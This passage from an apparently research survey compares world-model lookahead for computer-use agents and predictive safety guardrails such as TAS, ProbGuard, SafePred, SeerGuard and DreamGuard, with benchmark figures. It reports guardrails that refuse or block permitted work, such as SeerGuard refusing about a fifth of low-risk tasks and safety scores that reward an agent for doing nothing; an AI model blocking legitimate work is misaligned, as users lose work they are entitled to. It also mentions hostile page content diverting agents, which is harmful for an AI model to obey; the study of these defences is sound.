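With the smaller proposer, lookahead beat DAR by almost seven points, even though it failed every date exercise, which the proposer alone nearly always solved. This lead may reflect DAR's weakness as much as lookahead's strength, since DAR was trained on recordings of full-sized websites, which differ from the miniature pages tested here. With the larger proposer, lookahead did worse than no selection.

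### Real future screenshots instead of predictions

In *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave the evaluator the actual results of actions instead of predictions. This removed the objection that DAR only shows Code2World's predictions to be poor. For each of three candidate actions, their system copied the agent's virtual machine, carried out the action on the copy, and took a screenshot. It could continue for up to three steps. Fewer than 1% of these screenshots differed from what later happened on the agent's own machine, usually because a web page had changed in the meantime.

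Testing with real screenshots is much more favorable to the agent than testing with any world model's predictions. A real screenshot can show facts that are missing from the current screen, such as a delivery charge or an error message, which no model could predict reliably.

The researchers also gave the agents tutorials for 360 desktop tasks from OSWorld-Verified and 169 tasks in scientific programs from a benchmark called ScienceBoard. For 110 of the desktop tasks, they found a tutorial online and had a person complete the task by following it. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the rest after searching the web and looking at the starting screen. Both the proposer and the evaluator could read the tutorial. The table gives success rates in per cent, with up to 50 steps for the desktop tasks:

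| What the agent had | Desktop, Qwen3-VL-8B | Desktop, Qwen3-VL-32B | Desktop, Qwen3.8-27B | Science, Qwen3-VL-32B | Science, Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer only | 34.5 | 44.9 | 65.7 | 14.8 | 29.0 |
| Proposer and tutorial | 45.6 | 51.7 | 68.2 | 36.1 | 44.2 |
| Proposer, tutorial and evaluator | 46.8 | 57.4 | 71.0 | 40.2 | 48.3 |
| The same, with outcomes predicted in words, one step ahead | 40.2 | 54.0 | 71.7 | 35.3 | 42.6 |
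| The same, with real screenshots, one step ahead | 43.1 | 57.5 | 70.7 | 39.1 | 49.1 |
| The same, with real screenshots, three steps ahead | 47.5 | 58.0 | 72.3 | 42.4 | 49.9 |

Tutorials produced most of the improvement, and the evaluator added a little more. Predictions in words lowered the success rate in four of the five columns. Real screenshots one step ahead made almost no difference, but three steps ahead they raised the success rate in all five columns, by 0.6 to 2.2 points. None of these five differences is statistically significant, but because all five are positive, a small benefit is more likely than none.

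The tutorials were unusually good. Most came from a strong model that had seen the starting screen, and they specified the buttons and values needed for that task. One author compared 20 of Gemini's tutorials with human-written ones for the same tasks and preferred Gemini's in 17 cases. Such instructions already give an agent much of what lookahead is supposed to provide.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore repeated part of the experiment without tutorials, using Qwen3-VL-32B on the desktop tasks:

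| What the evaluator saw | Up to 15 steps | Up to 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate actions only | 43.8% | 47.4% |
| WebDreamer's predictions, one step ahead | 41.4% | 47.0% |
| WebDreamer's predictions, two steps ahead | 40.1% | 47.5% |
| R-WoM's predictions, two steps ahead | 44.9% | 49.4% |
| Real screenshots, one step ahead | 44.7% | 46.8% |
| Real screenshots, two steps ahead | 48.0% | 50.6% |

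Showing agents the real outcomes of the next two steps raised success by three to four points. WebDreamer's predictions gave no benefit here, although they had helped in its own shopping test, and R-WoM's predictions added one or two points. The modest gain from perfect foresight suggests that better world models alone would not have improved these agents much.

### R-WoM retested

Nguyen and colleagues also compared R-WoM, which lets both its world model and its evaluator read tutorials, with an evaluator that read tutorials but received no predictions. Mei and colleagues had compared R-WoM with an agent that read tutorials without simulating, but not with such an evaluator. In the new comparison, R-WoM's advantage disappeared. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the evaluator without predictions completed 39.5% of the desktop tasks, compared with 32.6% to 36.9% for R-WoM at its three horizons. The figures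 were 47.9% against 45.8% to 48.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B, and 67.1% against 65.5% to 66.5% with Qwen3.8-27B.

The retest differed from the original R-WoM. Nguyen and colleagues used their own tutorials, and they rewrote the rollout prompt because the original prompt often produced badly structured rollouts. When they examined more than 30 of the new rollouts, they still found wrong or inadequate descriptions of the next screen. The proposer, which couldn't read the tutorial, also sometimes failed to suggest any good action. For instance, it might keep suggesting ways to do a task that was impossible according to the tutorial.

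### How agents misuse accurate outcomes

To find out why real screenshots helped so little, Nguyen and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash identify the causes of 2,116 failed attempts in which the evaluator had seen the real outcomes of its options. The most common cause was that the agent misjudged whether the task was complete, and often stopped too early. The next most common was that the evaluator misjudged progress, for example by choosing an action that had already failed.

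In one task, a user wanted to reopen the last browser tab they had closed. The agent pressed the right keys and the tab came back. The evaluator could then have chosen to report that the task was done, but it chose to press the same keys again. In another task, the agent was looking for a setting in a long preferences window. The real future screenshot showed that scrolling further would not reveal the setting. The evaluator noted this but chose to scroll anyway.

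Gemini's main diagnosis matched the researchers' in 90% of the cases they had sorted by hand. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is reasoning about outcomes, not the fidelity of the predictions. This conclusion goes a little too far, because an experiment with real screenshots cannot contain prediction errors. Fidelity still matters, since agents usually did better with real screenshots than with written predictions.

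Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, had reported a similar problem in January. Their agents could choose at each step whether to act or to try the action in an exact copy of the environment. The tasks were far from web browsing: crossing a frozen lake without falling in, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, finding a place in a simulated home, and moving objects with a robot arm. The researchers tested nine models, all now old. These are the averages for six of them:

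| Model | Success without simulator | Success with simulator | Tasks where the model used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35% | 27% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 7% |

Of the nine models, only the two GPT-5 models improved on average with the simulator, and six did worse. Five models used it in fewer than 30% of the tasks. The abstract reports that some agents simulated less than 1% of the time, but that figure comes from a separate test in which models answered questions about pictures with the help of a video generator.

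Using the simulator more often did not help. Llama 4 Maverick used it in nearly every task and its performance fell the most, and agents that had to simulate before every action did even worse. Qian and colleagues found that agents misread the simulated outcomes, planned too much, and got stuck repeating actions. Part of the loss may come from the paper's algorithm, which counts simulated actions towards the step limit, so an agent that simulates often has fewer real actions left.

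GPT-5's results on the two puzzles are more encouraging. Its success rate rose from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban. In both puzzles, a single wrong move can ruin the attempt, and each move has a simple result that is easy to see in the picture.

### How well the replies in favour of lookahead hold up

One defence of lookahead is that few developers have a trained evaluator for their software, and that predictions help weak agents more. The results support the second claim for weak proposers. On AndroidWorld, lookahead with a separate evaluator added 7.2 points for the weakest of three proposers and 1.4 for the strongest. But DAR's gains also shrank with stronger proposers, probably because they make fewer mistakes to correct. The evidence suggests that weak evaluators benefit less from predictions than strong ones. Of three evaluators given the same Code2World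 predictions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B did worse than it did without them, and Claude Opus 4.8 gained the most. Predictions seem to be most useful to an evaluator that has no training for the task but reasons well enough to interpret them.

Another argument for lookahead is that one-step predictions reveal little about actions whose benefits come later, and Tang and colleagues measured decision value only for one step. Nguyen and colleagues' test without tutorials supports this argument, since real screenshots helped at two steps but not at one. Longer horizons have not helped with predicted screens, however. Claude Opus 4.8's gain on AndroidControl fell from 2.5 points at one step to 1.8 at two and 1.9 at three, and WebDreamer's success rate also dropped beyond one step. The argument therefore holds for accurate predictions of future screens, which current world models don't provide.

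Averages can also hide the cases where lookahead is useful. When Qwen3.8-27B was shown real screenshots from two steps ahead, its success rate in Celestia, an astronomy program, rose from 41.4% to 54.5%. One task was to travel to Neptune in at most five steps. The tutorial said to press G, double-click or right-click, but only right-clicking worked, because the tutorial had left out a step that the other two methods needed. The agent without lookahead pressed G, stayed at Earth and ran out of steps. The agent with lookahead tried all three on copies of the machine, saw a menu with a "Goto" command after the right-click, and finished in four steps. In Lean, a program for writing mathematical proofs, the same lookahead lowered the success rate from 28.2% to 16.7%. Each program had only about 30 tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain, but lookahead may be worth using in some programs and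 not in others.

Using predictions only to choose among actions an agent has already proposed may also be a mistake. Xu and colleagues compared four forms of prediction for phone apps and found that phone agents are often so confident that their candidate actions hardly differ, which leaves an evaluator little to choose from. Showing the agent predictions before it proposed an action helped more. Prediction can also be part of an evaluator's training. Yu and colleagues trained one model both to score actions and to predict their effects, and agents did better with this model than they did alone or with world models that produce the next screen.

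An agent can also use a prediction after it acts, to check the result. *Right Screen, Wrong Transition* (2026) describes a world model that predicts what the next screen should be like, so the agent can notice when something else appears. The model ranked the real next screen first 68.3% of the time, compared with 44.6% for a method that relied on memorized outcomes. This check might help an agent that keeps repeating a failed action, but it comes too late to prevent a mistaken purchase.

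The most important reply is that choosing the recorded action is not the same as avoiding rare harm. DAR's training labels treat every other action as equally wrong, whether it opens a useless menu or deletes the user's photos. The usual scores don't distinguish these errors either. If three of the 3,000 AndroidControl steps included an action that would place an order twice, and predictions stopped the agent from choosing it each time, the share of correct choices would rise by at most 0.1 percentage points, which is too little to notice.

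None of these experiments counted harmful actions, so they provide no direct evidence for or against this reply. The closest result is the simulated checkout in *From Word to World*, but that experiment did not include a comparison with an agent that judges its options without seeing a prediction. That kind of comparison was decisive for R-WoM.

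## How safety constraints enter the plan

To avoid rare harm such as an unwanted purchase, a planner needs to measure harm as well as task progress. The planner can subtract predicted harm from an action's score, remove dangerous candidates before comparing the rest, limit the harm expected over the whole task, or check how likely the agent is to reach a forbidden state. A predictive guardrail is a check that predicts the consequences of a proposed action and blocks or revises the action if they break a rule.

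### A penalty in the score

Suppose a user asks a web agent to book a flight that can be changed later. The agent has found a cheap fare, but the booking page doesn't show whether it allows changes. "Book now" is worth 0.90, on a scale where a completed task is worth 1. "Read the fare rules first" is worth 0.85, because the extra steps take time and can go wrong. Booking now has a probability p of buying a ticket that the user can neither change nor refund, and the planner counts that loss as 10. Reading the rules does no harm. With a penalty for harm, the score of an action a is

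score(a) = V(a) − L × p(a)

where V is the action's value for the task and L is the loss if the harm occurs.

| Predicted p | "Book now" | "Read the fare rules first" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 | 0.85 | Read the rules |
| 0.005 | 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 | 0.85 | Tie |
| 0.001 | 0.90 − 0.01 = 0.89 | 0.85 | Book now |

If the true probability is 0.02 and the world model predicts 0.001, the planner books the flight. The true value of that choice is 0.70, so the error reduces the value achieved by 0.15. The prediction was off by less than two percentage points, which would barely affect an ordinary fidelity score.

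Finding such an error by running more simulations takes a lot of computation. Even if the world model used the true odds, 20 rollouts of the booking would include no harmful outcome 67% of the time. The planner would need 149 rollouts for a 95% chance of at least one. A world model trained mostly on successful sessions would probably predict the harm even less often.

### A limit on each action

A planner can instead remove every candidate whose predicted harm is above a fixed limit, leaving

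A_safe = {a : p(a) ≤ p_max}

With a hard limit of 0.01 and a correct prediction of p = 0.02, the planner can't book yet, however high booking scores. A penalty allows trade-offs that the hard limit rules out. If reading the rules were worth only 0.60, a planner with a penalty would book at p = 0.02, because booking would still score higher, at 0.70.

The hard limit doesn't help if the world model predicts 0.001, because booking passes the filter and then wins by 0.90 to 0.85. A limit of 0.0005 would block this booking, but it would also block almost every other one, since a language model rarely has grounds for such certainty.

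Letting the planner try again after a filter blocks an action makes it more likely that a harmful action gets through. If the filter wrongly passes one harmful action in ten and the planner proposes three in turn, the chance that at least one gets through is 27%, assuming the filter's errors are independent.

A limit protects against a bad prediction only if it doesn't depend on that prediction. For example, the agent's software could block any payment until its log records that the agent has opened the fare rules. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) recommends a separate safety layer that enforces hard limits whatever the planner proposes, in addition to a dry run before the action. Independence also matters because hostile content on a page can mislead both the agent and the world model. But fixed rules cover only the situations the developer anticipated, so the developer may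 also require the user's approval for some actions, regardless of their predicted risk.

### A limit on harm over the whole task

A limit of 1% risk per action would allow a plan with ten actions that each have a 1% chance of causing harm. If the risks are independent, that plan has a 9.6% chance of causing harm at least once.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) deals with this by adding a cost function c and a budget d to the usual decision process. The agent should

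maximize E[ Σ γᵗ R(xₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to E[ Σ γᵗ c(xₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

As before, xₜ, aₜ and R are the state, action and reward. E is the average over all possible outcomes, c measures harm, and d is the highest average total harm the developer will accept. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) applies this framework to text generation and credits it to a 1999 work by Altman.

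A limit on average cost can allow a policy that takes a risk in some sessions and avoids it in others. "Book now" has an expected cost of 10 × 0.02 = 0.2, so with a budget of 0.1 the best policy books immediately in half of all sessions and reads the rules in the other half. This policy meets the budget on average, but the sessions that book immediately still have an expected cost of 0.2. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for machines such as robots, points out that an expected budget does not guarantee safety in any single run.

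The discount factor γ also reduces the weight of harm that occurs late in a task. With γ = 0.95, a loss of 10 that occurs 20 steps in counts as only 3.6. On a shopping or travel site, the harmful action often comes at the end, so a developer may want to discount harm less than reward, or not at all.

To train an agent under such a budget, researchers often use a Lagrangian method, which turns the limit back into a penalty:

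max over policies, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_R − λ(J_C − d)

J_R is the expected reward and J_C is the expected cost. The developer chooses a cost budget, and training raises the penalty weight λ when the estimated cost is above that budget and lowers it when the cost is below.

*Web Agent Agentic Reinforcement Learning Decision Model Under Multi-Cost and Failure Risk* (Ma, Yue and Xu, 2026) presents a constrained method for web agents in which the costs are page requests, delays and failures, rather than harm to the user. It reports 10% to 16% more completed tasks under fixed budgets. These constraints are useful for limiting an agent's resource use, but an agent that quickly bought the wrong ticket would still do well on them.

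### Budgeting for the worst outcomes

Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, address the weakness of averages by budgeting for the worst outcomes instead. Their system, TAS, samples K possible outcomes of a proposed action, gives each a cost, and sorts them from lowest to highest. It then calculates

M = Σ wₖ cₖ, for k from ⌈αK⌉ to K

where cₖ is the k-th lowest cost and the weights wₖ add up to 1 and grow with k. With α = 0.95, only about the worst 5% of outcomes count. If 19 of 20 sampled outcomes cost nothing and one costs 10, the average is 0.5. M uses the two highest costs, 0 and 10, so it is at least 5.

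TAS compares M with what is left of a budget shared by all steps, so each risky step leaves less for later ones. If M is lower, the action goes ahead. If it is higher, TAS rejects the action and requests another, and after a few failed attempts it ends the task with a safe fallback response. A harm that appears in none of the samples still scores zero, so TAS weights a rare harm correctly only if the model predicts it in at least one sample.

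Pan and colleagues tested TAS against hostile content meant to divert an agent from its task. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-type tool use, TAS cut the attacks' success rate with GPT-5.2 from 6.8% to 1.4% and left the agent about as useful as before. On one part of a harder benchmark, the rate fell only from 69.8% to 48.4%. Using the average cost instead of the worst outcomes raised that rate to 77.8%, which supports TAS's focus on the worst outcomes. But the rate was 81.3% for the version with no budget, well above the undefended agent's 69.8%, so these partial versions must have differed from the undefended agent in some other way too. A test in which most attacks succeed also provides little evidence about rare harm, the problem TAS addresses.

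### The probability of reaching a forbidden state

A monitor can also estimate how likely the agent is to stay out of trouble for the rest of the task. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, present a monitor of this kind, originally called Pro2Guard. An expert first chooses a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on and whether the household robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state, and the expert marks some states as unsafe. ProbGuard then counts how often recorded sessions went from one state to another, which gives a table of transition probabilities called a Markov chain. While the agent runs, the monitor calculates

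P_safe(s) = P(the agent never reaches an unsafe state | it is now in state s)

and intervenes if P_safe falls below a threshold θ.

Suppose that in the booking task, half of the recorded sessions went from the search results to the checkout without opening the fare rules, 8% of those ended with the wrong ticket, and no other sessions caused harm. From the results page, P_safe is 1 − 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.96. At the checkout with the rules unread, it is 0.92. With θ = 0.95, the monitor does not intervene on the results page but does at the checkout, before the purchase.

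This chain predicts what the agent tends to do from a given state. It doesn't take the action as an input, so it isn't a world model in the usual sense. It can flag the checkout as risky, but it can't compare "Book now" with "Read the fare rules first".

It is also too coarse for rare harm. ProbGuard estimates the probability of going from state i to state j as

(nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ)

where nᵢⱼ is how often that transition occurred, nᵢ is how often the recordings left state i, and kᵢ is the number of possible next states. The added 1 prevents the monitor from treating an unseen transition as impossible. With 30 visits and three possible next states, an accident that never happened gets a probability of 1/33, or 3%, whether its real probability is 2% or 0.1%. The researchers did use 30 recordings per task. A formal guarantee on the estimate would have taken at least 185, and even that would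 have allowed an error of ten percentage points.

They tested ProbGuard on simulated driving and household tasks, not on websites. The household agent used GPT-4o-mini, now a very old model. ProbGuard either stopped the task or added a warning to the agent's prompt:

| Intervention | θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
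| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

At the strictest setting, stopping the agent prevented nearly all the harm but also kept it from doing most of its work. Warning the agent instead let it do most of the work, but more than five times as many runs were unsafe. The checks took under 50 milliseconds because ProbGuard can look up probabilities calculated in advance.

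### SafePred: written rules and two kinds of prediction

Counting transitions requires a short list of states, and a desktop full of programs has too many. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, February 2026) uses a language model to predict an action's consequences in words and compare them with written rules. In one example, an agent that has to get a Python project running is about to change the computer's own version of Python. This solves the immediate problem but breaks other programs that depend on the old version, and repairing them may mean reinstalling the system. A guardrail that judges only the current screen would probably approve the change.

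SafePred first uses a language model to extract rules from safety documents, merge duplicates, and store each rule with its scope, a description and a risk level. It also adds a general rule that every action must serve the user's goal.

Before each action, SafePred's world model receives the proposed action, the task, the rules, the recent steps, the agent's plan and a list of the elements on the screen. It makes a short-term prediction of how the screen will change and a long-term prediction of how the action will affect the task, for example by blocking later steps or making a change that the agent can't reverse. SafePred doesn't simulate the steps in between, because Chen and colleagues consider long rollouts too unreliable.

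The world model then lists the rules that the predicted consequences would break, and a formula turns that list into a risk score r(a). The agent may choose from

A_safe = {a : r(a) ≤ τ}

where τ is the risk threshold. The score measures the severity of the violations, not the probability of harm, so SafePred doesn't weigh a 2% chance of a bad ticket against a 0.1% chance. If no candidate passes, the world model explains the danger, suggests a safer way to continue, and has the agent revise its overall plan. The agent then proposes new actions, up to a maximum number of attempts. The published algorithm leaves open what happens after that.

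Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on 100 tasks from OS-Harm, a safety benchmark for computer-use agents, and on 84 tasks from WASP, which tests web agents against hostile content. The agent used GPT-4o and the guardrails used Qwen3-Max. HarmonyGuard, the main rival, also checks actions against written rules but doesn't predict their consequences. The table gives percentages of tasks:

| Guardrail | OS-Harm, rules obeyed | OS-Harm, completed | WASP, rules obeyed | WASP, completed |
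|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0 | 22.0 | 54.8 | 63.1 |
| General safety prompt | 95.0 | 16.0 | 77.4 | 54.8 |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0 | 24.0 | 92.9 | 76.2 |
| SafePred | 99.0 | 35.0 | 97.6 | 97.6 |

SafePred improved both safety and task completion, which is rare for a guardrail. It used about 248,000 tokens per task, compared with 133,000 for the unguarded agent, and took about three times as long.

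The evidence is weaker for long-term risks, which are the main reason for predicting outcomes. Chen and colleagues count 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as having such risks. The agent obeyed the rules in 41 of them without a guardrail and in all 44 with either SafePred or the general safety prompt, though with the prompt it completed only one task. The paper gives SafePred's success rate on these 44 tasks as 35.0%, but this is its score on all 100 tasks, and no whole number of tasks out of 44 comes to 35.0%. The other figures imply that the agent completed 11 of the 44 tasks (25%) with SafePred, one more task than without a guardrail.

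Prediction also did little to help recognize dangerous actions. When each guardrail labeled the steps of recorded WASP sessions as safe or unsafe, SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%. This comparison is the closest the paper comes to measuring decision value, although the two systems differ in more than their predictions. Much of SafePred's advantage on whole tasks therefore probably comes from its explanations and revised plans, which help the agent continue after a problem is found. A guardrail that only rejects actions can leave the agent stuck.

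### SeerGuard and DreamGuard

SafePred's checks are slow because a large language model writes out an analysis of every action. Two later systems use smaller models.

*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is designed for agents that operate phones. It first refuses any user request that is plainly harmful. During the task, a model with 8 billion parameters takes the screenshot and the proposed action, predicts the next screen in a short text, labels the action safe or unsafe, and gives a reason. If the action is labeled unsafe, the task ends.

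Real recordings of dangerous phone use are scarce, so Yu and colleagues combined general safety texts, labelled phone sessions, and invented descriptions of safe and unsafe actions in 100 popular apps. One invented example shows how hard the labelling is. The user asks the agent to buy a white T-shirt on Amazon, and the agent clicks the checkout button. The click is labelled unsafe because it leads to the payment page, even though the user asked for the purchase. A guardrail that learned to apply this label consistently would block every purchase.

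The tests used 150 high-risk and 100 low-risk tasks. Yu and colleagues report mainly weighted combinations of the results, but because they give several weightings, one can work out the approximate rates behind them:

| Agent | High-risk tasks completed | Low-risk tasks completed | Low-risk tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 37% | 92% | 1% |
| GPT-5.1 with SeerGuard | 13% | 65% | 22% |
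| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% | 93% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with SeerGuard | 16% | 69% | 26% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43% | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with SeerGuard | 13% | 34% | 17% |

SeerGuard prevented about two thirds of the harmful completions, but it also refused about a fifth of the low-risk tasks. The safety training mainly reduced these refusals. Without that training, its base model, used as the guardrail, let through 14% of high-risk tasks, almost the same share as SeerGuard, but refused 29% of low-risk ones.

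*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that predicts the effects of actions without generating any text. It summarizes the session in a fixed-length list of numbers and updates this summary after each step, so the work per step doesn't grow as the session gets longer. A small neural network takes the summary and the proposed action and predicts what the summary will be after the action. DreamGuard then estimates the risk that this action is harmful and the risk that the session is heading towards harm. A session can be heading towards harm even when each step looks routine. For example, an agent may publish confidential data by finding an internal file, moving it to a shared folder, and later creating a public link to it.

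DreamGuard combines the immediate risk with two running averages of the longer-term risk, using a rule called noisy-or. Leaving out the weights, it is

S = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

Risks of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 give S = 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.55, so several small risks can combine into a large one. The guardrail blocks an action if its immediate risk is too high, puts it on hold if only S is too high, and otherwise allows it. Lin and colleagues set both thresholds using recordings of safe sessions, so that only a chosen share of those sessions would cause an alarm.

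On SafetyDrift, the benchmark it was trained on, DreamGuard caught 96.3% of unsafe sessions and raised false alarms on 3.7% of safe ones. On three benchmarks it wasn't trained on, it caught 74% to 77% of unsafe sessions and raised false alarms on 10% to 29% of safe ones.

| | SafePred | SeerGuard | DreamGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for | Desktop and web agents | Phone agents | Agents that call tools |
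| Prediction | Next change and long-term effect, in words | Next screen, in words | A list of numbers |
| After a block | Explains, revises the plan, tries again | Ends the task | Stops the action, suggests no alternative |
| Time per check | 7 to 19 seconds | About 1.7 seconds | About 0.025 seconds |
| Readable reason | Yes | Yes | No |

The times come from different computers, and Lin and colleagues measured SafePred's. In their tests, SafePred caught only 15% to 38% of unsafe sessions, far fewer than its own paper would suggest. The gap may be partly due to a poor match between system and test, because the tests consisted mostly of tool calls, while SafePred was built for screens and depends heavily on the rules it receives. DreamGuard is fast enough to check every action, but developers and users can't read its prediction to see why it flagged an action.

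### Advice and enforcement

SafePred, SeerGuard and DreamGuard all have some power to stop an action. A developer could instead give the agent the prediction as advice. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) compares the two approaches. With advice, the agent may query a world model about an action and may ignore the prediction. With enforcement, the guardrail checks each action and makes the agent revise any it blocks.

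The evaluation used HarnessAudit, a benchmark of digital work with rules about tools, files and information sharing, and IS-Bench, a set of simulated household tasks. These results are for digital work. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and the safety score measures how well the agent followed the rules.

| Agent | Safety, no prediction | Safety, advice | Safety, enforcement | Completion, no prediction | Completion, advice | Completion, enforcement |
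|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

On digital work, advice made two agents slightly less safe and two slightly safer. Enforcement made all four safer, by 3 to 10 points, but lowered completion for three of them, by as much as 8 points. These results are better than the paper's title suggests, but the results on household tasks fit the title well. There, enforcement raised the share of tasks confirmed as both successful and safe from 20% to 33% for Gemini, but lowered it for the other three agents, most of all for GLM, from 28% to 21%.

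Enforcing safety also used more tokens. The average digital task used about 135,000 tokens without predictions, 288,000 with advice and 850,000 with enforcement, which is 6.3 times the number used without predictions. On household tasks, enforcement tripled token use.

Advice from the world model had little effect, partly because agents consulted it in only 25% to 47% of the digital tasks. They usually changed their action after consulting it, but the change corrected an unsafe action in at most 20% of cases. In some sessions, an agent took a prediction of zero risk as confirmation and proceeded without further checks. The 0.001 in the booking example would likewise give an agent a reason not to read the fare rules.

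Zhao and colleagues also tested the predictions separately, on recorded sessions, for up to six actions ahead. At longer range, several models stayed highly accurate overall but missed many more of the risky actions. Accuracy is misleading here because most actions are safe. If five actions in 100 are harmful, a model that predicts "safe" every time is 95% accurate and catches none of them. Part of the decline in detection is unavoidable for any guardrail that tries to give early warning, since predicting harm six actions ahead means guessing five actions that the agent hasn't chosen yet.

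Better predictions of the next step might not be enough either. Zhao and colleagues replaced the predictions with real results by running each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment. With Qwen3.5-27B, the safety score went from 85.1 to 84.7, and completion fell from 82.4 to 78.3. Running an action in the copy shows what that action does, but the agent can still make a harmful choice two steps later.

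### Why blocking nearly everything looks safe

In one test, Zhao and colleagues deliberately corrupted the guardrail's predictions by replacing the explanation for each verdict with irrelevant text. The guardrail kept its original verdict on whether each action was risky, so it still blocked much the same actions. Qwen3.5-27B's safety score rose by 3.5 points and its completion score fell by 10.5. The researchers take this as a sign that the safety gain doesn't depend on what the prediction contains, but the unchanged verdicts may explain it. The loss of completion suggests that the real explanations had helped the agent find a permitted way to finish.

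They then also reversed the guardrail's verdicts, so that it blocked actions it had classified as safe and allowed those it had classified as risky. The safety score rose to 90.1, the highest in the experiment, and completion fell to 13.7. Most actions in ordinary work are safe, so the reversed guardrail blocked most of the work. The safety score was high because it starts at 100 and loses points for violations, and an agent that does very little commits few violations.

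Other safety metrics also reward inactivity. When Lin and colleagues left out the first stage of DreamGuard's training, it caught 100% of the unsafe sessions in one benchmark but also flagged 92% of the safe ones. ProbGuard gave its longest warning of a driving violation, 38.7 seconds, at a threshold that also flagged every safe drive in the test.

An invented example shows what a fair comparison needs. Out of 100 tasks, an unguarded agent completes 80 safely, causes harm in 10, and fails harmlessly in 10. A selective guardrail prevents eight of the harmful outcomes but also stops eight of the good ones. Another guardrail blocks everything. If a safe completion is worth 1 and harm costs 10, as in the booking example, the results are:

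| Guardrail | Completed safely | Harmful outcomes | Tasks without harm | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 10 | 90% | 80 − 100 = −20 |
| Selective | 72 | 2 | 98% | 72 − 20 = 52 |
| Blocks everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

The useless guardrail scores best on tasks without harm, while having no guardrail scores best on safe completions. The selective guardrail has the highest total value when one harm is as bad as losing between 1 and 36 completed tasks. Above 36, it would be better not to use the agent for this work. A developer therefore has to decide how bad the harm is before choosing a threshold, because a single safety percentage doesn't measure that.

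A developer can also make refusal unattractive during training. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) multiplies the completion score by a safety score, which is 0 if the agent triggered any forbidden event and 1 otherwise. An agent gets full marks only by finishing the task safely, so it scores zero if it gives up on a task that has a safe solution. However, doing harm also scores zero, so an agent that doubts it can finish safely can't lower its score by trying. A penalty of 10 for doing harm would give it a reason to stop.

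Sometimes the agent can remove the danger instead of avoiding the action. *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) presents Veer, a guardrail for web agents on deceptive pages. Veer predicts whether an action the task requires would also do something the user didn't authorize, and if so, it changes the page first. For example, if a booking form has travel insurance already ticked, the agent could untick it and then book the flight. Veer completed more tasks safely than the other methods in all three of the paper's test settings. Most of the gain came from changing the page, and some came from predicting several steps ahead.

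## Irreversible actions and when to ask the user

If a guardrail wrongly lets an agent add the $31 disk to the cart, the agent can remove the disk, but it can't take back a confidential price list emailed to a supplier by mistake. A planner therefore needs to estimate how hard an action would be to undo as well as how likely it is to be a mistake. When undoing would be hard, it may be best to ask the user first.

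### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions by their effect on the outside world. Some, such as reading a file, change nothing. The rest fall into three classes:

| Class | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | A further action restores the earlier state exactly | Restoring an edited file from a saved copy |
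| Compensable | No action restores the earlier state, but one leads to an acceptable state | Refunding a payment, which returns the money but may leave a fee |
| Irreversible | Nothing undoes the effect or makes up for it at a reasonable cost | Disclosing a private message |

Researchers disagree about how to classify some actions. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, count any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message later. A correction fixes a wrong meeting time but doesn't help with a leaked price list. Since an agent uses the same "send" button for both, "irreversible" is the safer default label.

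Zhai and colleagues prove that once an agent has taken an irreversible action that conflicts with the user's wishes, no planner can fully satisfy those wishes. This follows directly from the definitions, but in practice it means the agent should leave irreversible steps until last. When buying a disk, for example, it can compare prices, fill the cart and check the address before it presses "Place order".

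Reversible steps also make it easier for users to change their minds. In 1,008 simulated runs, the user revised the request partway through. An agent that went back only to the first conflicting action did about as well as one that started over, which threw away 14.6 times as many completed steps.

### How restoring an old state can destroy later work

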